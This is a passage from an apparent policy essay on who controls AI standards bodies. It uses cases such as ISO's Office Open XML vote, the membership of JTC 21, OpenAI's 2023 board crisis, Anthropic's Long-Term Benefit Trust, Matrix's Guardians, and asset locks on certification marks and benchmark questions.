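Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the format, Office Open XML, to the joint information technology committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The same committee now oversees ISO's work on AI. Ecma used a fast track that skips the early drafting stages, even though the text was about 6,000 pages long and ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported.

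In September 2007 the format missed both of ISO's thresholds for approval. Only 53% of the participating countries that cast a vote said yes, well short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the limit of a quarter.

Sweden's national body drew the most criticism. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined shortly before the Swedish vote and supported the format. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in return, and Microsoft called the offer a mistake. The Swedish body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. As at NFPA, joining late did not break the rules.

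Delegates then met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to resolve about a thousand distinct comments. They discussed a minority of them and settled most of the rest in a single written vote. Afterwards several countries changed their position, and the format passed with 75% of participating countries in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but the management boards of ISO and the IEC rejected their appeals.

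ISO's voting thresholds worked as intended in 2007, and Microsoft's supporters could fairly say that the 2008 text was better because Ecma had accepted many changes. The weak points were Sweden's rules for admitting new voters and a fast track that left delegates too little time to consider objections. IBM lobbied hard on the other side, so the dispute was as much between suppliers as between suppliers and the public.

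### Who sits on JTC 21

The European committee for AI standards, JTC 21, also works through national delegations. Its parent organisation, CEN-CENELEC, consists of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025). Individual experts draft the text in working groups. The draft then goes to a *public enquiry*, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment through them. Normally, the national bodies then hold a *Formal Vote*, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight.

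EU law largely determines who may vote on these standards. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups receive EU money to take part, but they can't vote.

For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the committee's members. It searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

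The European Commission described the makeup of JTC 21 differently in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, which requires a login. The Commission did not give the response rate in its reply or explain whether a self-employed consultant counts as an independent.

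Both figures could be roughly right. The Commission had told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the Observatory missed 57. Employees of corporations and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the missing experts worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. By May 2025, the committee had grown to more than 300 experts, with over 1,000 more people in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

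Headcounts in JTC 21 also matter less than they seem to, because the national bodies, not JTC 21's experts, approve the final text. Each body consults a national committee before it votes. The Observatory counted two civil society members among 89 on the British AI committee. On the French committee, industry made up more than half and civil society 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. An officer of one national committee said that in practice about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text.

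National voting also favours companies with offices in many countries. A company can join the national body wherever it has a branch, while a small German firm can join only the German one. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same view and turned out to "all have the same line manager". A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC recalled similar cases. According to the Observatory, Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, but can choose how forcefully to present it.

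The IETF's rules require its nominating committee to check for shared employers, but participants in JTC 21 often can't tell who shares one. The Commission says that the internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants also may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission rejected applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but not to publishing participants' employers or limiting how many delegations one company can lead.

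In the most important dispute on record, some large companies reportedly pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing ISO standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's rules on quality management. That standard deals with risk to an organisation, whereas the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard in a working group led by the small-business representative. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, according to the Observatory.

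ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the group approved its draft unanimously in October 2025. The finished text, EN 18286, became the first standard that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The outcome suggests that large companies don't simply dictate the results. The companies' proposal failed partly because the Commission could refuse to recognise it, a check that purely voluntary AI standards don't have.

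### Taking shortcuts with consensus

Other JTC 21 drafts ran so late that CEN-CENELEC changed the procedure. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberate delay. According to a presentation among the papers of the Council of the EU, the drafts were late because the subject was difficult, consensus took time and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Simcoe's method could help to separate these explanations, but JTC 21 does not keep public records like the IETF's, which the method requires.

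In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the Formal Vote if the national bodies approved it at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) stressed that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. It called the measures exceptional and temporary.

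Skipping the Formal Vote disadvantages people who object during the enquiry, because JTC 21 then deals with their comments in the next version. A consumer group could point out a real flaw in a bias test and see the test published unchanged. ANSI's procedure would require an answer before approval. Drawing the small group from active experts also favours organisations that can afford to keep someone active all the time.

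Several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair then took these concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures. CEN-CENELEC had a difficult choice, since the missing standards were also holding up the law. But companies affected by a standard can cause a delay without meaning to, and the fast track reduced the influence of everyone who comments late.

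The European Commission proposed a regulation on standards in October 2026. It would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society and academics, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent. She had already raised the lack of public access to JTC 21's minutes and list of members in an April letter to the Commission's president.

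### Copy protection on the web

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web standards and gives each member organisation one vote. Greater transparency and better attendance would not have settled its 2017 dispute.

The dispute was about Encrypted Media Extensions, a way for browsers to play copy-protected video. Engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification. Supporters argued that viewers would get copy-protected video anyway, and that a common interface would be safer than the browser plug-ins of the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, pointed out that American law can punish people for breaking copy protection even when they are looking for security flaws. It asked members to promise not to sue researchers for this, but they couldn't reach an agreement.

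W3C's rules allowed its director, Tim Berners-Lee, to approve a standard over formal objections, and he did so in July 2017. The EFF then gathered enough support from other members to force a vote of the whole membership, the first such appeal in W3C's history. In September, members voted 108 to 57 to publish the standard, with 20 abstentions, and the EFF resigned from W3C.

Nobody packed the meeting, the objectors got their appeal, and a clear majority supported the director, so no rule failed. But the result would have been different under the two-thirds threshold that ISO and many ANSI committees require. Excluding abstentions, 108 of 165 votes (65.5%) supported the director, two short of two-thirds.

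The EFF complained that the standard protected the members' businesses at the expense of outsiders. Many of the security researchers who faced the legal risk did not belong to W3C, so they had no vote, whatever the approval threshold.

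## Guardian boards

A *guardian board* can protect outsiders who have no vote, such as the security researchers in the W3C dispute. Guardians answer to no member or investor, and they can override or replace people who do. At W3C, guardians could have delayed the standard until the companies promised not to sue researchers.

### What makes a guardian independent

If the members of a standards body choose its guardians, they will tend to pick people who agree with them. Many organisations therefore let serving guardians choose their own successors. This prevents members from replacing a guardian they dislike, but it also prevents everyone else from doing so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, warn that such boards may have a severe accountability problem. They suggest that governments or AI safety organisations could appoint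 a few directors at AI companies, though they would not give a government the majority.

One long term gives guardians more freedom than several short ones, because guardians who want another term have a reason to avoid making enemies. They also need protection from dismissal. A rule that only fellow guardians can dismiss a guardian gives little protection if someone else can change it.

A guardian board also needs money to pay its guardians, staff and lawyers. If the members provide that money each year, they can withhold it during a dispute, when the guardians most need lawyers.

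Some guardians can veto particular decisions, and others appoint and dismiss the people in charge. A veto can stop members from weakening a safety test but can't make them write one. The power to dismiss a chief executive can influence more decisions, but it is a clumsy way to change a single one.

Guardians also can't veto something they only hear about afterwards. OpenAI's board did not know about the release of ChatGPT until after it happened, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). Guardians at a standards body would need to see drafts, test results and unresolved objections early, and have staff who understand them.

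### The case against guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who are legal scholars at Harvard, studied companies that raise money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for a social mission. They found only three where the mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

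1. A company can reward managers for raising its share price, but a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. The company therefore can't pay guardians according to how well they serve it.
2. Investors can't dismiss self-appointed guardians, so the guardians don't have to fear for their jobs either.
3. Investors, founders and employees who own shares will press the guardians to put profit first. With no reward for resisting, guardians may give in and do too little.
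4. Guardians may also do too much, because nobody can stop them from acting on a mistaken or personal idea of the mission.
5. When guardians act against the people who supply the money and skills, those people fight back, and the mission may end up worse off than before.

Earlier critics mostly worried about the third point. Fried and Reiter add the last two, and call it "double trouble" when guardians harm both the investors and their own mission. They favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

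### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board with eleven seats. Nine independent directors elected one another, and Unilever appointed the other two. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive after consulting the board, and controlled finance and operations.

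The two sides kept their arguments private for about twenty years. The independent directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 because they objected, which would mean the arrangement worked as intended at least once.

In July 2021 the directors decided to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not allow Zinger to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, went against the board's wishes by also promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

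Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose fund held $111 million of its shares. Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time, so the boycott explains only an unknown part of the fall.

In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories, although Ben & Jerry's directors had wanted to end those sales. The directors sued, but the transfer had already gone through.

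In the settlement that followed, the directors did win $5 million from Unilever for human rights and humanitarian groups, though Unilever kept a right to object to the recipients. Unilever later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken these promises, but Unilever denied it.

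Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws so that no independent director could serve more than nine years, and counted the years already served. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors lost their seats. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

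In Fried and Reiter's view, the directors had too much freedom, and they did choose a fight they couldn't win. The directors also had too little power to protect their position. Unilever could complete the transfer before a court heard their objections, and Magnum could change the rules they served under. In their first lawsuit, the directors also accused Unilever of refusing to pay them.

### Five days at OpenAI

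OpenAI's guardians had far more legal power. In 2023 a nonprofit's directors controlled the company that built and sold OpenAI's AI models. Microsoft owned 49% of that company and had committed up to $13 billion. OpenAI warned every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Personal conflicts and worries that he was selling new products too hastily seem to have played a part. Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the public did.

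Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, his co-founder Greg Brockman and their colleagues. By 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped to dismiss Altman. On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

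The investors had no vote to overturn the board's decision. The employees got it reversed because they could leave together and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors had also given the employees little evidence against Altman, which made it hard for anyone inside the company to side with the board.

Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later left to start competing companies. Because both had a reputation for caution, Fried and Reiter suggest that the board may have made OpenAI less safe. That is possible, but both might have left anyway, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have done under a different chief executive. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the company after it reorganised in 2025.

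Two public failures are also a small sample. The Waterbury factory case suggests that guardians who talk a company out of a bad idea don't make headlines. The evidence from Denmark, where nonprofit foundations own many large companies, is more encouraging. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that most studies find such companies perform about as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence about their effects on society, but it is also fairly positive.

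Fried and Reiter reply that these foundations rarely have to choose between profit and their mission. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, pays for medical research with the company's profits. The reply is convincing, but it narrows their argument. Guardians are most likely to fail when they must impose burdens on people whose cooperation they need, and an AI safety standards body would put its guardians in that position.

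### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic's guardians are the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. They don't run Anthropic or sit on its board, but they elect a majority of the directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic says recent appointments include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

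In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81.3 billion. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of shares in the company's filing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a narrow set of issues |
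| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters, from a single share |
| N | Strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The Trust now appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the appointment of the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But in April 2026 one of the Trust's four appointees was Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president. If the three directors chosen by the founders voted with her, they would outvote the Trust's other three appointees.

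The Trust can remove its directors, but it has no direct veto over the release of a model. If a majority of the board wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would have to find new directors in time to stop the release. Before the share offering, Anthropic's charter gave the Trust only five days' notice of certain major transactions and no right to block them.

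Previously, a large majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic did not publish the exact majority required. Now all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote must agree to dissolve the Trust, so any one founder can stop investors from dissolving it.

But the trustees have no such protection if the founders agree. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's ordinary holdings at 1.6% of the total vote. With the Class F share, the seven founders together have about 61%. They can dissolve the Trust on their own if the Class F share counts in that vote, but if only Class A shares count, they have about 22% and need votes from other shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over safety.

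Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay releasing its Mythos model for several months, although the company felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. The Trust has not yet had to win a public dispute with the founders, so nobody knows whether it could.

### Guardians over members who can leave

A standards body has no investors, so its guardians can't make anyone's shares worthless. But its members can take their money, engineers and products elsewhere, much as OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

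Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers, agree to require safety tests only for models above 15 units of computation, a threshold none of their own models reach, and a guardian board vetoes the text. The companies can accept a stricter threshold, or they can publish the same text through another body under a new name. Large AI developers already belong to several standards bodies, so another would be easy to find.

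How much companies lose by leaving depends on who relies on the original standard. If insurers and hospitals ask for that body's certification mark by name, the companies will probably stay and negotiate. If customers will accept any respectable-looking certificate, the guardians' veto has little force, even though their legal powers are the same.

Guardians risk losing fewer members when the members disagree with one another. If the guardians strike down the threshold of 6 units that helps Alder at the expense of Birch and Cedar, only Alder has a reason to leave. A guardian board can therefore protect neutrality between members at fairly low risk, but protecting the public against all the members at once is much riskier because they share a reason to leave. They are still rivals, though, and having to agree on a new home and who would run it may slow their departure.

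Guardians who know this may approve a weak standard without voting on an alternative. Outsiders would see no veto or resignation, and could easily assume, wrongly, that the guardians supported the standard. Requiring guardians to publish their reasons for each approval would at least give critics something to examine.

A standards body can also give its guardians a narrower job than benefiting humanity. They could check whether the drafters answered every serious objection, whether participants disclosed their employers, and whether anyone has weakened a test without new evidence. Outsiders could then judge the guardians' work, which partly answers Fried and Reiter's first point. But guardians who check only the procedure may have to approve a bad result. NFPA's board was in that position when the steel companies packed the meeting without breaking a rule.

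### Matrix and its main vendor

The closest example among open standards is Matrix, a specification for encrypted messaging. People on different Matrix servers can talk to each other, just as people with different email providers can. Matrix's creators worked at New Vector, a company that sells Matrix software and services and renamed itself Element in 2020.

The Matrix.org Foundation was set up in 2018 to take over the Matrix standard. *Introducing the Matrix.org Foundation Part 1 of 2* (2018) set out plans to appoint at least three more directors, called Guardians, and to transfer all Matrix.org property from New Vector to the Foundation. The Foundation would also register as a community interest company, a British legal form for companies that serve a community. The Guardians alone appoint and remove the Spec Core Team, the experts who manage the specification.

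The Guardians were never wholly separate from the vendor, Element. The official company register entry, Companies House's *The Matrix.org Foundation C.I.C*, listed Matthew Hodgson, Element's chief executive, as a director from October 2018. Jon Crowcroft, a computer science professor, joined in May 2019, and both were still directors in May 2025. Hodgson brought deep knowledge of the technology to the Foundation, but he had a conflict of interest whenever Element and the rest of the community wanted different things.

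Such a conflict arose in November 2023, when Element announced that it would continue developing Synapse and Dendrite, two programs for running Matrix servers, under its own control. The Foundation had hosted both programs until then, although Element's employees did nearly all the work. Element complained that other companies were making money from the software without contributing enough to its upkeep.

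The earlier licence let anyone use the code in closed products. Element chose a stricter open-source licence, under which anyone who modifies the software and offers it as an online service must share the changes with the service's users. It also asked outside contributors for permission to sell their code under other terms, so that customers who disliked the new licence could pay for an exception. Competitors could not sell such exceptions for Element's new code.

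The Foundation kept the specification and the older versions of the programs. The earlier licence allowed anyone to *fork* the code, or develop it separately, so the Guardians had no legal way to stop Element. They could have hired developers to continue the Foundation's versions, but the Foundation didn't have the money. It had a managing director and four full-time staff in 2025, according to *The Foundation Update*.

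Element had a reasonable case, since it had paid for most of the work and kept the new versions open source. The Guardians can protect the specification from Element, but they still depend on Element to make it useful, because Matrix users need working servers as well as a neutral text. If the Guardians approve a feature that Element doesn't want to build, few people may be able to use it until someone else writes the code.

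The Foundation was also short of money. In *Standing again for the Matrix Governing Board* (2025), a member of its finance committee wrote that the way forward was "far from clear, and time is short". The costs under discussion included the Foundation's public server, matrix.org. Guardians in this position have a strong reason not to upset a large supporter, whatever their legal powers.

The Foundation has tried to give the wider community more say. It announced an elected Governing Board in December 2023 and held the first elections the following spring, according to *Governing Board Elections 2024* (2024). Under the *Terms of Reference for the Governing Board* (2024), eight groups can elect up to 23 people in total, and the Foundation's managing director has another seat. Companies and other organisations that pay for Platinum, Gold or Silver membership can elect nine of the 23, and individual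 members can elect four. The remaining ten seats go to other community groups and the Foundation's own people, including three Guardians.

The rules also bar a candidate if someone from the same corporate group already sits on the board. Most representatives serve for two years. The board is supposed to approve the budget and any commercial partnership worth more than $50,000.

The document that sets out these powers also describes the board as advisory and says that the Guardians don't have to follow its recommendations. The Guardians can rule a candidate ineligible if they think electing them would harm the Foundation, and nobody can amend the board's terms without the Guardians' consent. In *Standing for the Matrix Governing Board* (2024), a candidate in the first election expected that the board could "shout about" a harmful decision "but not actually block it".

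Matrix has therefore put its Guardians above its paying members, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation gives Platinum members most of the seats on the board that controls the money. The Matrix arrangement makes it much harder for a company to buy control, but it also leaves the community unable to vote out a Guardian who favours Element or does the job badly.

### Accounting standards and public authorities

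The IFRS Foundation provides one model for overseeing a guardian board. Companies in more than 140 countries follow its standards when reporting their profits, assets and debts. Companies, accountants and investors have strong views about these rules because a change in wording can turn a reported profit into a loss.

The foundation has 22 trustees. They appoint the members of the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules, and check that it consults properly, but they don't decide what the rules say. Trustees normally serve a three-year term, renewable once. Full-time members of the standards board must give up their other jobs, so they can bring expertise from an accounting firm without still working for it.

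Trustees nominate new trustees, but a separate Monitoring Board must approve each appointment. Its members are public authorities, including the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Japan's Financial Services Agency. The trustees therefore answer to someone other than the companies that must follow the standards. No single government can appoint a trustee, which gives some protection against political favourites.

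The Monitoring Board dates from 2009, shortly after the trustees had come under strong political pressure. During the financial crisis, European politicians wanted banks to be able to stop valuing some assets at their collapsing market prices. The EU threatened to write its own exception if the international rules didn't change. In October 2008 the trustees let the standards board skip its usual public consultation, and the board changed the rule within days.

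Banks could then report smaller losses than under the old rule. Supporters argued that market prices had become meaningless in the panic, and that American banks already had similar flexibility. Many investors objected that the change hid bad news when they most needed to know about it.

The Monitoring Board might not have prevented this, because the European Commission, which had pressed for the change, became one of its members. Public authorities can protect guardians from the companies that a standard affects, but governments sometimes want the same thing as those companies. Like a dissatisfied member, the EU could also stop using the standard as written.

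## Asset locks

An *asset lock* legally bars a body from passing its money, marks or rights to members, owners or buyers. Without one, members of a standards body could get around its guardians by selling its certification mark or moving it to a friendlier organisation. Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's directors in a similar way, by transferring the Israeli sales rights before a court could hear the directors' objections.

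An AI safety standards body owns few physical assets, and an asset lock that protects one kind of property may not protect another.

| Property | How someone could take or spoil it | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Members share it out when the body closes, or an insider buys something too cheaply | Charity law, or the statutory lock on a community interest company |
| Name and certification mark | The body sells them to a buyer who lowers the standard | A separate owner, or an outsider who must consent to any sale |
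| Domain names | Whoever controls the account sends visitors elsewhere | The same separate owner |
| Copyright in texts | The owner stops others from publishing the standard | An irrevocable open licence |
| Patent licences | A member leaves and demands royalties | Promises that outlast membership and bind anyone who buys the patents |
| Unpublished test questions | A developer trains its model on them | An outside custodian and a confidentiality contract |

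### Locks on money

A community interest company (CIC), the British legal form that the Matrix.org Foundation uses, has an asset lock set by statute. Its directors may not give property away or sell it for less than it is worth. The law makes exceptions for gifts that benefit the community and for transfers to a charity or another CIC, if the company's articles name the recipient or a government regulator consents. When a CIC closes, it pays its debts, returns the shareholders' original capital, and transfers the rest to another body with an asset lock.

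Some CICs have private shareholders, who can receive at most 35% of the profits available for distribution. A CIC with £1 million of such profits could pay them up to £350,000 and would have to keep the rest. A CIC can't avoid the cap by becoming an ordinary company.

This lock protects the value of a CIC's property better than it protects the property itself. Suppose a CIC owns a certification mark worth £5 million. It can sell the mark to an investment firm for £5 million, though not for £1. The money stays in the CIC, but the firm then decides who may use the mark and what they pay. The regulator can investigate and, in serious cases, remove directors, but it takes a light-touch approach and relies heavily on complaints.

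Trademark law gives certification marks some extra protection. In Britain and the United States, the owner of a certification mark may not sell the kind of product it certifies. Alder, one of the invented AI developers, therefore couldn't buy the mark and put it on its own models, but it could still help fund the mark's owner.

An insider, such as a director, who buys something from an American 501(c)(3) charity for less than it is worth must repay the difference and pay a tax of 25% of it. If the insider doesn't repay in time, they owe a further tax of 200% of the difference. When a charity closes, its remaining assets must go to a public or charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce this.

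A charity also may not substantially benefit a narrow private group, even if no insider gains. In 1989 the US Tax Court refused charity status to a school for political campaign workers because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans. A charity that wrote safety standards mainly to help three AI developers would risk losing its status for a similar reason.

501(c)(6) trade associations, such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Linux Foundation, have a weaker lock. The special tax on deals that favor insiders doesn't apply to them, and federal tax law doesn't require them to leave their remaining assets to a public purpose when they dissolve. Members can sometimes share what is left, depending on state law and the association's bylaws.

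### A separate owner for the name

A standards body can't sell its name if a separate trust owns it. In 2005 the Internet Society and a research nonprofit that had helped run the IETF set up the IETF Trust to hold the IETF's trademarks, domain names and rights in its texts. The IETF's nominating committee appoints three of the Trust's five trustees, and the steering group and the Internet Society appoint one each.

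The trustees hold the name and don't write standards, so the engineers who do write them can't sell it. Contributors keep the copyright in their work but give the Trust a permanent licence to publish it and let later working groups revise it. The trustees have recently been moving this property into a nonprofit corporation, which should be easier to administer but keeps the same division of labour.

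The Trust also holds the name and web addresses of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the master lists of internet addresses and protocol numbers. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, runs IANA and used to own its name. In 2016 it transferred the name to the Trust, which licenses it back. If the internet's technical communities ever choose a different operator, the Trust can license the name to that operator, so ICANN can't use the name to make itself irreplaceable. An AI standards body could use the same arrangement for its certification mark, so that a captured secretariat couldn't keep the mark after being replaced.

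Many corporate projects transfer their names to a host foundation instead. The Linux Foundation's *Form of Trademark Assignment* (2022) covers trademarks, accounts and domain names. The donor authorises James Zemlin, who heads the foundation, to sign any further documents needed to secure these assets, so a company that later regrets its gift can't hold up the transfer by refusing to sign. But the new owner is a trade association, and its corporate members have a say in who runs it.

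### Texts that nobody can take back

Copyright in a standard matters less if everyone already has permission to use the text. The Creative Commons Attribution licence lets anyone copy, change and republish a text, even for profit, as long as they credit the source. The copyright owner can't withdraw this permission from people who follow the terms.

Such a licence allows a fork. If Alder, Birch and Cedar weakened a safety test, a university and an insurer could republish the old, stricter version and maintain it themselves. They would need a new name, because the licence covers the text but not the trademark. Their version's influence would depend on customers, who might keep asking for the familiar mark.

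The right to fork also helps companies that want to escape from guardians, because an open licence lets anyone who leaves take the whole text, whatever their reasons. The IETF is more cautious. Outsiders may copy and translate its standards, but in most cases they need permission to publish a modified version.

Patents can also make a fork less useful. The owner of a patent on part of a standard may have promised free licences only to people who implement the official version. Someone who changes the standard may then need a new licence from a company that opposes the change. This is a bigger problem for technical formats than for a list of questions for auditors.

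### What Appia's members keep when they leave

Appia, the new project for AI assessment criteria, relies on its host, the Joint Development Foundation, for its legal structure. The foundation's *Start a Project* explains that each new project becomes a "series" of one company, in effect a separate legal compartment that has its own rules and can hold copyrights. The foundation, which is also a 501(c)(6) body, advertises this as a "consortium in a box".

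Joint Development Foundation projects sign a standard charter and choose from a menu of copyright and patent policies. The Appia Foundation promises on its website that its specifications will be free to use, but doesn't name the policies it has chosen. Its three membership levels (steering, general and contributor) match the standard charter. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a good example of how the charter works in practice. It writes specifications for recording where a photo or video came from, and OpenAI sits on its steering committee. The Trust over IP Foundation, which works on digital identity, has the same charter clauses on trademarks and withdrawal as C2PA, so Appia's are probably similar.

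C2PA chose the Creative Commons licence for its texts. A company that leaves C2PA keeps the copyright in whatever it wrote, but can't stop C2PA or anyone else from using it. Under another available option, the project owns the copyright in the combined text, which would make the text easier to manage but also easier to restrict.

For patents, C2PA uses W3C's policy, under which members license the patents needed for an approved specification without charging royalties. According to the C2PA charter from the Joint Development Foundation, a member can leave at any time, but its existing promises remain in force. A departing member must also license patents that apply to anything in a draft 45 days before it left, if the steering committee later approves that material. If a member resigned on 1 October, it would still owe licences for what was in the draft on 17 August, but not for a feature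 added in September. Anyone who bought the patents from that member would have the same duty.

Like any member, Alder may exclude a particular patent by giving written notice before the committee approves a specification. The other members can then redesign the part that the patent covers or negotiate.

A departing member loses its vote and gets no refund of its fees, which the Linux Foundation holds on the project's behalf. It keeps its own brand, but the charter gives it no claim to the project's brand. Working groups need the steering committee's approval to use the project's trademarks, even on finished specifications.

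The trademarks are less secure if many members leave together. The steering committee tries to decide by consensus, but it can close the project with the votes of three-quarters of its regularly attending members, or six companies on a committee of eight. The charter doesn't specify who would then get the name, so that would depend on the project's other agreements with its host. Founders can easily misjudge who will keep a trademark. In a US case that the law firm Finnegan analysed, a joint venture dissolved but kept the trademarks that one of its owners had brought to it.

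Clubic says this framework provides neutral ground because no single shareholder controls Appia and the members share the intellectual property. The framework protects members well from one another, since no company can take back its text or make a surprise patent claim against the rest. It protects outsiders less well from the members as a group, who manage the project's assets through the steering committee and can vote to close the project.

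### Who owns the test questions

Most of Appia's material becomes more useful as more people read it, but test questions often become less useful. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model on the answers, and the model will then score well without being any safer. Tests also gradually become less effective even when developers use them honestly.

The Joint Development Foundation's standard charter works well for open specifications but would work poorly for secret questions. Information that members disclose in a working group is not confidential, even if they mark it as confidential. Members need approval to make it public, but that rule doesn't stop an AI developer from using it privately. A body that wanted to keep questions from developers would have to store them where its developer members couldn't access them.

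A contract to fund a test can also include terms on who may see it. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems OpenAI had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Epoch was withholding the solutions to about 50 problems as a check, and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Some mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

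There was no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on an unwritten promise from the company whose models were being tested. A safety body could avoid this by paying authors itself and giving the copyright to a custodian outside the industry, such as a university or public laboratory.

Owning the test questions doesn't keep them secret if the test runs on the developer's servers. The developer can record any question an evaluator sends to the model over the internet. The custodian would need a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, or a copy of the model to test on other hardware. Developers have reasons to refuse to provide a copy, because a frontier model is worth far more to a thief than a set of questions.

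### The attempted sale of .org

The best-known test of an asset lock in internet governance began on 13 November 2019, when the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry (PIR) to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. PIR runs .org, the domain where many charities have their websites. The price was $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

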